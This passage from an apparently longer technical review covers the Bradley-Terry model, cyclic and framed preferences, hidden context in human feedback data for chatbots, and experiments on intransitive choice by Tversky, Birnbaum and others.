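Small samples produce a cyclic component even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. With thirty comparisons per pair, the customer's sum of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.67, so her record is no real evidence against the model. A later section describes a test that accounts for this sampling error in human votes on chatbots.

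### How the split relates to the fit

Maximum likelihood works with probabilities and the split works with log odds, but the two nearly agree when choices are close to even. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves this from the score equation. For small t, the logistic function is approximately

σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4,

with an error of order t³. Substituting this for both the observed and the fitted frequencies turns the score equation into

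Σ w [ℓ − (a − b)] = 0,

summed over A's opponents. This is the condition for the least-squares scores. For the customer in the example above, least squares puts curry 0.46 above pie, and the exact Bradley-Terry fit puts it 0.47 above.

Xing also calculates the error from leaving out the cyclic component. Near even odds, the divergence between the true probabilities and the best Bradley-Terry model is one eighth of the cyclic component's weighted mean square (in natural logarithms). For the customer, this gives 0.0096 bits per comparison, while the exact figure is 0.0086. The rule is much less accurate for strong preferences, giving 0.87 bits for the 90% cycle when the exact figure is 0.53.

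When the odds are not close to even, the two methods can rank options differently. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 82% and B beats C 90%, with equal numbers of comparisons. A has the higher Borda score, 0.685 against 0.675, so Bradley-Terry puts A first. Least squares puts B first, because the step from 82% to 90% is large in log odds. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, treat the least-squares scores and the Borda scores as separate quantities that an analyst might want to estimate. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, conclude that comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee that a fit to wins and losses recovers the score part of the log odds.

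### A reversal without a cycle

The fit can contradict the majority even when the majority choices form a perfect ranking. In an example from Xing, a careful judge values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The people comparing them have limited attention, and they notice B's advantage over C more easily than A's advantage over either. The log odds for each pair are the true difference multiplied by the attention it gets, which gives ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number.

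Every majority favours the better option. The log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so the cyclic component is 5ε/3 per pair, which is larger than A's lead of ε over B. Subtracting it gives A a log odds of ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3 against B, so the fit ranks B first.

The reversal also occurs when ε is not tiny. With ε = 0.4, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The exact Bradley-Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model predicts that A will beat B only 47% of the time. These choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced them. Collecting more comparisons would make the prediction more precise but would not correct it.

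Whether B's higher score is a mistake depends on what the score is used for. B wins more often against a randomly chosen opponent, 64% of the time against A's 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. An analyst who wants the option that does best on average can accept the result, but one who wants to know which of two options people prefer should look at the direct comparisons between them, since the scores give the wrong answer here. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the term pairwise majority consistency for the requirement that a method return the majority's ranking whenever there is one. The Borda rule fails this requirement, and so does Bradley-Terry in this example.

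### When no finite scores exist

Cycles distort the scores, but they also help to keep them finite. Ford's condition for finite scores holds exactly when a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. In such a chain, each option has beaten the next at least once.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that no chain of wins leads from salad to curry. We can then split the options into a lower group, containing salad and everything it reaches through a chain of wins, and an upper group containing the rest. Nothing in the lower group has beaten anything in the upper group. Adding a constant to every score in the upper group therefore raises the predicted probability of every observed choice between the groups, without changing the predictions within each group. If there are no such choices, the likelihood stays the same. Either way, the likelihood has no single peak at finite scores.

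The condition is also sufficient. If one score moved far above another, then somewhere in the chain of wins from the lower option to the higher one, an option would have beaten another with a much higher score. The model would then give almost no probability to a choice the person made, and the likelihood would fall towards zero. The best scores are also unique, up to a constant added to all of them, because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every other direction.

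Choices that always follow one ranking fail this condition, so the gaps between their scores grow without limit. The same thing happens in Xing's example if the analyst replaces each pair's votes with the majority choice. A then wins both its comparisons and B wins one, which restores the right order, but the scores are no longer finite.

Butler and Whelan show that in such cases the fitted probability that one option beats another depends on the chains of wins between them. If chains connect the two options in both directions, the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the option at its start beats the other with probability 1. If there is no chain either way, as when A has beaten both B and C but B and C have never met, the data allow any value. They add that when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its step limit, it is usually because some scores are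 not finite.

Analysts generally deal with this by regularisation, adding something to the data or the likelihood that discourages extreme scores. One method adds a small number ε of imaginary wins in each direction. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, shows that the choice of ε can change the ranking. In his example, option 1 beat option 2 twice and lost once, option 4 beat option 3 twice and lost once, and option 1 beat option 4 in their only meeting. Adding 0.1 wins each way to every pair ranks the options 1, 2, 4, 3, while adding 0.5 ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3.

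To fix this, Yan adds imaginary wins only to pairs that have been compared. The ranking in the example stays at 1, 2, 4, 3 for every value of ε he tried from 0.001 to 2, but the distances between the options still depend on ε. Option 4 has a thousandth of option 1's worth at the smallest value and two thirds of it at the largest.

Another common method subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of each score, which is equivalent to assuming that the scores come from a normal distribution. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes software that offers this option for ranking language models. Suppose a customer always chooses curry over pie, pie over salad and curry over salad, thirty times each. If the assumed distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the fit puts curry 2.5 above pie. The gap is 6.2 if the standard deviation is 10, and 4.3 if it is 1 but she answers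 300 questions about each pair. In all three cases the fit puts pie exactly halfway between curry and salad, even if she loves curry and can barely tell pie from salad, because her answers contain no information about the strength of her preferences.

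## What the fit returns when answers depend on framing

So far each pair of options has had one choice probability. If answers also depend on the frame, each pair has a separate probability P(A over B | f) for every frame f. An analyst who ignores the frame sees only the average,

P(A over B) = Σ s(f) P(A over B | f),

where s(f) is the share of the pair's comparisons that used frame f. The fit then finds the scores closest to these averages, which depend on the analyst's choice of frames as well as on the chooser.

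### Order bias

Suppose A's score is 1 above B's, and coming first adds 3 to an option's log odds of being chosen. When A comes first, its log odds are 1 + 3 = 4, so it is chosen 98% of the time. When A comes second, its log odds are 1 − 3 = −2, so it is chosen 12% of the time. If the two orders are equally common, A wins 55% of the time, and the fitted gap is only about 0.2. Averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the true gap, because the order bonus cancels.

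Pooling shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gaps of 1, 1 and 2 become log odds of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54. The two smaller log odds no longer add up to the largest, as Bradley-Terry requires, so with enough data the analyst would reject the model even though the chooser's underlying scores are consistent. The ranking stays the same because the pooled probability still rises with the true gap.

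The ranking of A and B may change if one order is more common than the other. If A comes first in less than 44% of its comparisons with B, B wins most of them and gets the higher fitted score.

Averaging log odds often fails in small samples. With thirty questions in each order, the chooser has a 58% chance of picking A every time it comes first, which makes the observed log odds infinite. A model that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977 avoids this by estimating the bias from all the pairs together. As Butler and Whelan describe it, the probability that option i beats option j when i comes first is

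γwᵢ / (γwᵢ + wⱼ),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the worths and γ is the advantage of coming first, which is the same for every option. In the example, γ is e³, or about 20. The fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins, as before, and does the same for the total wins of whichever option came first. Butler and Whelan also describe a version in which every option has two worths, one for coming first and one for coming second. That version allows the bias to differ between options, but it no longer gives each option a single utility.

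Both versions need a record of the order in which the options were shown. Without one, a chooser who always takes the first option looks exactly indifferent, because every option wins half its comparisons. The pooled choices also satisfy every condition in the earlier sections. A very strong bias hides preferences almost as completely. If being shown first adds 10 to an option's utility and A's true utility is 1 higher than B's, A wins 50.005% of the pooled comparisons, a lead that would take hundreds of millions of answers to detect.

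### Biases that differ between pairs

Order bias can also produce a cycle when there are no preferences. Suppose a canteen menu lists two dishes at a time, and a customer who is indifferent between them takes the first one two times in three. If the menu always lists curry before pie, pie before salad and salad before curry, she will choose each dish over the next on about 20 days out of 30. Her record will match that of the customer whose choices ran in a circle. Listing each pair in both orders equally often would remove the cycle.

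Balancing the order is not enough if the bias is stronger for some pairs than for others. Let A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose A is a long text that people rarely read to the end. In pairs that include A, coming first adds 4 to an option's log odds of being chosen, while order has no effect between B and C. With balanced orders, people choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 56% and B over C 73%. Every majority favours the better option, but B has the highest Borda score, so the fit ranks B first. Limited attention caused the same kind of reversal in the earlier example from Xing.

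### Biases that belong to an option

Other biases don't make the choices any less consistent. The original customer's worths were 4 for curry, 2 for pie and 1 for salad. If the menu now prints a photograph of the salad that multiplies its odds against any other dish by 8, she will choose salad over curry two times in three, curry over pie two times in three, and salad over pie four times in five. These are the same frequencies as before with the names of the dishes changed, and Bradley-Terry fits them perfectly, with worths of 8 for salad, 4 for curry and 2 for pie.

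Xing gives the general rule for a bias that adds b(A) − b(B) to the log odds of A over B. If attention is the same for every pair, the fitted score of each option A is its true value, scaled by attention, plus b(A). The log odds still sum to zero around every cycle, so no test for cycles can detect the bias. Xing's examples are preferences for familiar formats and for concise answers.

To find such a bias, an experimenter has to vary the feature separately from the option, for instance by photographing each dish in turn. This is harder with the length of a chatbot's answer, because shortening an answer also changes its content. The analyst also has to decide whether preferring longer answers is a bias at all, since some readers may want the extra detail.

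### Reward, attention and defaults

In the earlier example from Xing, the log odds were the true difference in value multiplied by attention. Xing's full model adds a default:

log odds = default + attention × (difference in reward),

where reward is the true value and the default covers any other tendency to pick one option, including order and format effects. If every pair can have its own attention and default, choice probabilities alone cannot separate the three. An analyst can pick any rewards and any attention levels, and then set each default to whatever makes the total right.

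For example, the customer's log odds of choosing curry over pie were 0.69, which several utility differences could explain. Curry may be better by 0.69, if the customer gave the choice full attention and had no default. It may be better by 6.9, if the customer gave a tenth of that attention and had no default. Or pie may be better by 1, if the customer gave full attention but had a default of 1.69 in favour of curry. Swapping the order of the dishes would reveal only the part of the default that depends on order.

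Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that are higher for the majority's choice in every comparison will then fit. The data may therefore determine the ranking but not the distances between rewards. If the majorities form a cycle, no rewards fit without defaults.

A nearly even split can therefore mean that two options are close in value, or that they differ greatly in a way people rarely notice. Xing worries most about the second case because a subtly harmful AI answer may fall into it. Low attention also makes data less informative. Suppose the true difference is 1, there is no default, and the analyst knows how attentive the chooser is. Any method then needs at least 4 comparisons at full attention, and at least 325 at a tenth of full attention, to identify the better option with at most a 5% chance of error.

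Other measurements may help tell the two cases apart. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference in closeness was known. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of that difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. But these were judgments of angle, not preferences, and people can answer slowly for reasons other than a small difference between the options.

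### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences the answers but is not an input to the model that learns from them. An unrecorded frame is one example. Others can include the chooser's identity, mood and reading of the instructions.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses its customers' comparisons of answers to train a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most customers slightly and harms poorer ones a lot.

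Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 below that of leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but every comparison would come out the same. No method could distinguish these two cases using only the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility.

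When every pair is equally common, the fit still ranks options by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with hidden context this amounts to replacing each utility with its percentile among the options in the same context and averaging over contexts. However badly one group needs an option, it can count for no more than first place in that group's ranking. The researchers point out that this limit may be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ranking by Borda score also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting.

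Fixed-score models assume that hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Under that assumption, the fitted ranking matches average utility, except for some unusual noise distributions. The assumption fails in the Pell Grant example, where income affects one option much more than the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. It gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. One version is the Thurstonian model with a separate mean and standard deviation for each option. Another divides the utility scale into fixed steps and estimates a probability for each step. Both versions yield r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the options' means. The researchers attribute the rest to hidden context.

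They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged half the pairs of chatbot replies on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied to each pair. In the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined.

The distributions also helped with safety. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply and compared a harmful reply with a safe one for each. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The second version of their method did so 32% of the time. This fell to 13% when they ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalises replies that score badly on either standard. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with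 68% for the standard model.

### Groups that pairwise data cannot reveal

Distributional preference learning treats the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws. Hidden context usually makes them correlated, since someone judging harmlessness applies that standard to both replies. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise choices cannot identify these correlations in a Thurstonian model. For example, if all options have the same mean utility, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations. The correlations can be identified from choices of the best of three options.

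Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a simple case of the same problem. If half the population has the opposite tastes to the other half, answers split evenly on every pair, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. When each person answers only one question about a pair, the two groups cannot be detected, however many people answer.

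Choices among three options can distinguish divided tastes from indifference when choices between pairs cannot. Suppose a canteen serves a mild, a medium and a hot curry. Each step up in heat adds 2 to a curry's score for half the customers and subtracts 2 for the other half. Customers split evenly between any two curries, but when offered all three, only 12% choose the medium one and 44% choose each of the others. Indifferent customers would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem which shows that choices among three options identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided the options vary enough and people's tastes do not affect which options they see.

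In practice the gain may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. A method that sorts users into groups predicted the two opposed groups' preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy from pairwise choices, and with 58% accuracy for both from choices among three options. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%.

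Asking the same person more than once also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two answers per person are enough to estimate how much people differ in how strongly they prefer one response to another. Common estimation methods cannot do this from anonymous answers. Identifying each person's tastes takes far more answers, at least one suitably varied comparison for every feature that affects the reward.

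In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish three explanations for an even split: everyone answers at random, half the people firmly prefer each option, or nobody has a preference but the question forces them to pick. Comparing different people's answers can't separate these cases, because two people disagree half the time in all three. Asking the same people again identifies firm preferences, because people who have them give the same answer each time. Letting people abstain identifies the third case. Lopsided results are also ambiguous. If 70% of answers favour A, as many as 60% of the people may have no preference, with half of them picking A by chance and the other 40% of people preferring it.

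The repeated question should also swap the order of the options. Someone who always takes the first option would answer an exact repeat the same way, and so appear to have a firm preference.

### Theories of choice with frames

Economists have asked what preferences remain when choices depend on the frame. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) models a chooser as a function that takes a set of options A and a frame f and returns one option from A. The frame might be the order in which the options are listed, a default option or a deadline. For example, a chooser may keep the default unless another option is better by more than a fixed amount.

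An observer who doesn't see the frames knows only which options a person sometimes chooses from each set. Salant and Rubinstein give conditions under which such a record fits a single transitive ranking. They assume first that the person follows one ranking within each frame, as when one menu makes a customer think about health and another about price. Second, they assume that if she sometimes chooses an option from each of two sets, she sometimes chooses it from the two sets combined. In the resulting ranking, one option is above another exactly when she chooses it over the other in every frame. This ranking may be incomplete, but a stronger version of the second assumption makes it complete, with ties.

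Salant and Rubinstein warn that the ranking may still be far from a person's actual preferences. Suppose a customer takes the first dish on the list that is good enough, or the last dish if none is. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. She likes curry much more than pie, but both are good enough, so she takes whichever comes first. Her record fits a complete ranking in which curry and pie are tied. An observer must know the order of the list to work out how she chooses, and even then her choices between the two dishes do not show that she likes curry more.

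*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) independently develops a similar framework for judging what makes people better off. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. This relation, written P*, cannot form a cycle as long as the person chooses something from every set. If A were above B, B above C and C above A, she could never choose any of the three when all were available. This argument depends on choices from sets of more than two options, so P* can form a cycle if the dataset contains only pairs.

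The resulting ranking is incomplete. People who waver choose each option at least occasionally, so a definition that requires B never to be chosen over A would rank almost nothing in the data that Bradley-Terry models describe. An analyst could relax "never" to "less than half the time". With an order bonus of 3, A would then rank above B only if its score was more than 3 higher. If three options scored 5, 1 and 0, the first would rank above the other two, but those two would not be ranked against each other. The pooled fit would rank all three. Adding frames can only remove rankings, and a single odd frame can remove many. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their criterion is "not universally discerning", but argue that analysts can refine it on principled grounds.

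Salant and Rubinstein object to inferring well-being from choices at all, because the two are in principle independent. In a later paper, Bernheim replies that inferring well-being from choices or measuring it directly also raises serious conceptual problems, and he defends defining welfare by choice instead. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* criticises both theories on different grounds, arguing that frames matter for welfare even when the chooser does not control them.

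To apply either theory, someone must also decide what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a husband for a particular woman. Her identity could formally be the frame, but matching the same man with a different woman is a different outcome, so it is rational to choose differently for different women. Requiring agreement across frames does not remove a bias that all the frames share. If every version of the menu has the photograph of the salad, the customer will usually choose salad over curry whatever the order of the dishes, and the relaxed version of P* will rank salad first.

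## Experiments on whether people's preferences cycle

Early experimenters found it hard to detect cyclic preferences. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven studies of preference from the 1950s and early 1960s, none of which found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky thought experimenters were unlikely to find cycles unless they chose the options using a theory of how people decide, so he designed a set of gambles based on such a theory.

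### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's five gambles ranged from a, a 7/24 chance of $5.00, to e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step from a to e added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. The expected value (the prize times the chance of winning it) rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

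Tversky did not expect everyone to choose this way, so he began with a screening session. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates compared the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair three times each. He kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and usually took e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles to make their earlier answers harder to remember. Participants always had to choose one of the two gambles, and they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

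Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. The table shows five of the first participant's ten choice frequencies, next to the predictions of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all ten.

| Pair | Observed | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 48% |
| b over c | 85% | 56% |
| c over d | 80% | 48% |
| d over e | 85% | 49% |
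| a over e | 15% | 51% |

The five fitted scores are almost equal, so an analyst who saw only the scores would think this person hardly cared which gamble they got.

Tversky's explanation was that people ignore small differences on one attribute until they add up. Under the rule he called a lexicographic semiorder, a person compares the options on the most important attribute and turns to the next one only if the first difference is too small to matter. One participant described doing this, but did not think it could lead to intransitive choices. Tversky illustrated the rule with an imaginary car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model. The buyer accepts power steering, a radio and power brakes one at a time, because each adds little to the price. When the price reaches $2,593, the buyer would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for all the extras.

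Cycles can occur even if people take every difference into account. In Tversky's more general additive difference model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, gives each difference some weight and adds up the results. Suppose each 25 cents of prize counts for 1 point, a difference of k steps in probability counts for 0.3k² points, and each step up in probability lowers the prize by 25 cents. The person then chooses the larger prize when two gambles are one step apart, because 0.3 points is less than 1, but the higher probability when they are four steps apart, because 4.8 points is more than 4. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this model guarantees transitive choices only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

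In a second experiment, 36 students compared college applicants instead of gambles. Each applicant's profile gave percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of the students passed a similar screening. For each of them, Tversky estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability had to be before it decided the student's choice, and he built new profiles around that threshold. Their majority choices formed cycles in 31% of all sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he expected from the best-fitting transitive probabilities.

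Tversky wrote that he was asking whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether preferences are transitive in general. The screening did not bias the test of any one participant, because the main data came from new sessions. But because of the screening, the six-out-of-eight result can't be used to estimate how common people with cyclic preferences are.

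### The dispute over the statistics

In 1985 the mathematical psychologists Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's gamble data and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Tversky had compared his test statistic with the ordinary chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a condition made of inequalities because the closest permitted probabilities then lie on the edge of the permitted region. Cycles also arise easily by chance when choices are close to even. Ignoring ties, someone who made every choice between pairs of five gambles by tossing a coin would show at least one majority cycle about 88% of the time.

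Few researchers noticed the reanalysis. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They also report that a 2005 Bayesian comparison favoured Tversky, but object that it left out the models they consider most plausible.

A mixture of rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if every ranking in it is consistent, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead. For five gambles, this means testing 20 separate inequalities. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one, but only one participant did so significantly. The participant in the table broke six, but the largest sum was 2.15 against a limit of 2, which sampling error could easily explain (p = 0.34). With eight tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm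 can be as high as 34%.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, one gave every gamble the same expected value, and one offered prizes such as 40 coffees or 15 sandwiches. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce two or three.

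These results show that mixtures of rankings can account for nearly all the data, but they do not rule out cyclic preferences. Someone whose preferences cycle among three options, but who chooses in the cycle's direction only 65% of the time, would satisfy the triangle inequality. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations, but the researchers drew these at random from outside the permitted region. The test cannot detect a noisy cycle inside that region, however many times the person answers. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, and argue for their own model on the grounds that it is simpler.

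### Estimating errors from repeated answers

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak, but he objected to any test based on separate choice frequencies, because opposite cycles can cancel out in one person's answers, as they can in a group's. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example in which 66 of a person's 100 sets of answers form one cycle and the other 34 the opposite cycle, yet the choice frequencies around the cycle add up to 1.98, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

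Choice frequencies can also make a person with consistent preferences look intransitive. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, imagines someone who always ranks X above Y above Z, but makes errors in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X then add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2 even though the person has only one ranking. Such cases can be settled only by looking at the combinations of answers, which the surviving records of Tversky's experiment do not include.

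Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may or may not form a cycle, stay the same during a short session. Each answer then has some probability e, below one half, of contradicting them. If the experimenter asks the same question twice in a session, the two answers differ only when exactly one of them is an error:

P(answers differ) = 2e(1 − e).

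If answers differ 18% of the time, for example, the error rate e is 0.1. Each question can have its own error rate, and the calculation does not require preferences to be transitive.

Repeating all three questions helps separate errors from true cycles. With an error rate of 10% on each question, someone who ranks A above B above C will give cyclic answers 9% of the time, but the same cyclic answers twice only 0.7% of the time. Someone whose true preferences form a cycle will give that cycle twice 53% of the time. The method can still go wrong if people remember their first answers and repeat them, since a repeated mistake looks like a true preference.

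### Lotteries based on the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles with lotteries inspired by the paradox that independent random quantities can form a cycle in which each is likely to exceed the next. In one set of three, X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. X is likely to pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, so anyone who always picks the lottery likely to pay more will choose in a cycle.

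One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered the three questions for each of 11 such sets twice, with other tasks in between. One set was a control of a more standard type, and its answers formed a cycle only 6% of the time. In the other ten, the rate ranged from 18% to 59% and averaged 26.5%. The set above had the highest rate, but most of its cycles ran the opposite way to the prediction. Students tended to choose the certain £10 over X, Z over the £10, and X over Z, so picking the likelier winner cannot explain these cycles.

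If every student had drawn a new ranking independently for each question, at most a third of the answers could have formed cycles. Fixed rankings with errors could produce cycles up to half the time, but only if everyone guessed on one pair and never made an error on the other two. Errors also don't explain why the more consistent students cycled more. The 51 who changed at most 10 answers between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other 49 averaged 4.6.

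Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51% of students truly had the unpredicted cycle in the set above, and 34% and 38% in the other two. The average over all 11 sets was 18%. The true-and-error model fits the set above poorly, so the 51% is only a rough estimate, but 26 students gave that cycle in both rounds.

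Two answers per student cannot show whether a few people always cycle or many people sometimes do. To find out, Birnbaum gave 22 people questions of the same design in 30 sessions, asking each question twice per session. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions further apart. Regenwetter and colleagues' significance tests assume that each answer is an independent draw, and this pattern undermines that assumption.

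### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) separate preferences from noise by measuring how long each choice takes. Their method relies on the well-established finding that people decide more slowly when two options are close in value.

Let v(x,y) be the strength of a person's preference for x over y, which is negative if they prefer y. Each time they face the pair, their momentary strength of preference, V, is v(x,y) plus noise with a mean of zero. They choose x if V is positive and y if it is negative, and the further V is from zero, the faster they choose. The noise can have any shape and can differ from pair to pair. The true preferences, given by v, may also form a cycle.

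The test asks whether, for every time limit t, the person makes at least as many x choices as y choices within that time:

P(chooses x within t) ≥ P(chooses y within t).

If this holds for every t, the person prefers x or is indifferent, and if the inequality is ever strict, they strictly prefer x.

The reason is that faster choices come from larger values of V. Choosing x within the time limit means that V is at least some amount s, and choosing y within it means that V is at most −s. The condition therefore says that P(V ≥ s) is at least P(V ≤ −s) for every positive s. The mean of V is the area between these two curves,

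∫ [P(V ≥ s) − P(V ≤ −s)] ds,

so it cannot be negative. Since the noise averages zero, the mean of V is v(x,y).

Suppose that the canteen customer with three moods always assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to her first, second and third choices. She prefers curry to pie by 1 in two moods, and pie to curry by 2 in the third. The larger gap makes her pie choices faster, so within a short enough time limit they outnumber her curry choices. The condition therefore fails, and the method does not yield a preference for curry, although she chooses it two times in three. More generally, in any mixture of utility assignments, v(x,y) is the difference between two average utilities. These differences add up to zero round a cycle, so they cannot all be at least zero with one of them positive.

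Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments on choices between lotteries. In the table, a violation means a failure of weak stochastic transitivity, and the percentages are averages over participants.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015 | Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
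| Possible cycles with a violation | 21% | 15% |
| Violations that transitive preferences plus noise cannot explain | 19% | 40% |

The remaining violations could come from noise or from cyclic preferences, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Of the possible cycles for which response times settled every preference, 19% were intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

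Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences, but that conclusion depends on two assumptions that could fail. The theorem applies to exact probabilities and distributions, while the experimenters had only a limited number of choices per pair. One participant classified as intransitive chose in the direction of the cycle 13, 18 and 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that errors are slow. If people sometimes choose the larger prize hastily and regret it, these fast mistakes will look like strong preferences. The researchers checked for inattention and found no significant difference in the rate of violations between the first and second halves of sessions.

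That participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance to the 41% chance. This cycle runs the opposite way to Tversky's, because the participant chose the better probability when the gambles were close and the bigger prize when they were further apart. In both cycles, the person accepts small trade-offs one at a time but rejects them when they are combined.

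### How common cycles are

Cycles appear to be uncommon outside options designed to produce them, and small changes to those options can remove most of the cycles. When Tversky tried his screening questions on 36 more students, 13 met the criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the gaps in probability were wider and eight when the gaps between prizes were narrower. If all 36 had guessed, five or six would have met it. Butler and Pogrebna changed the prizes in the set that had produced the most cycles, making X pay £15 or £5 and Z pay £30 or £3, and cycles fell from 119 of 200 sets of answers to 42. In their control set, one student in a hundred gave the same cycle twice.

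Tversky's rule also seems to describe few people. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of lexicographic semiorders and found that few people's choices were compatible with any such rule. Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations of the triangle inequality in only four of 107 sets of group data, many from studies designed to find cycles. That figure is weak evidence about individuals because, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez pointed out, pooling people's choices can hide cycles that run in opposite directions.

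Almost all of this evidence comes from small gambles, and the car buyer is only an illustration. Cycles in everyday choices would be hard to observe because, as Tversky noted, someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y has usually finished deciding and may never compare z with x.

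## Experiments on framing and preference reversal in people

Cyclic preferences are hard to produce, even with gambles designed for the purpose. Experimenters can much more easily change which option people favour by altering the answer format, the wording or the other options on offer.

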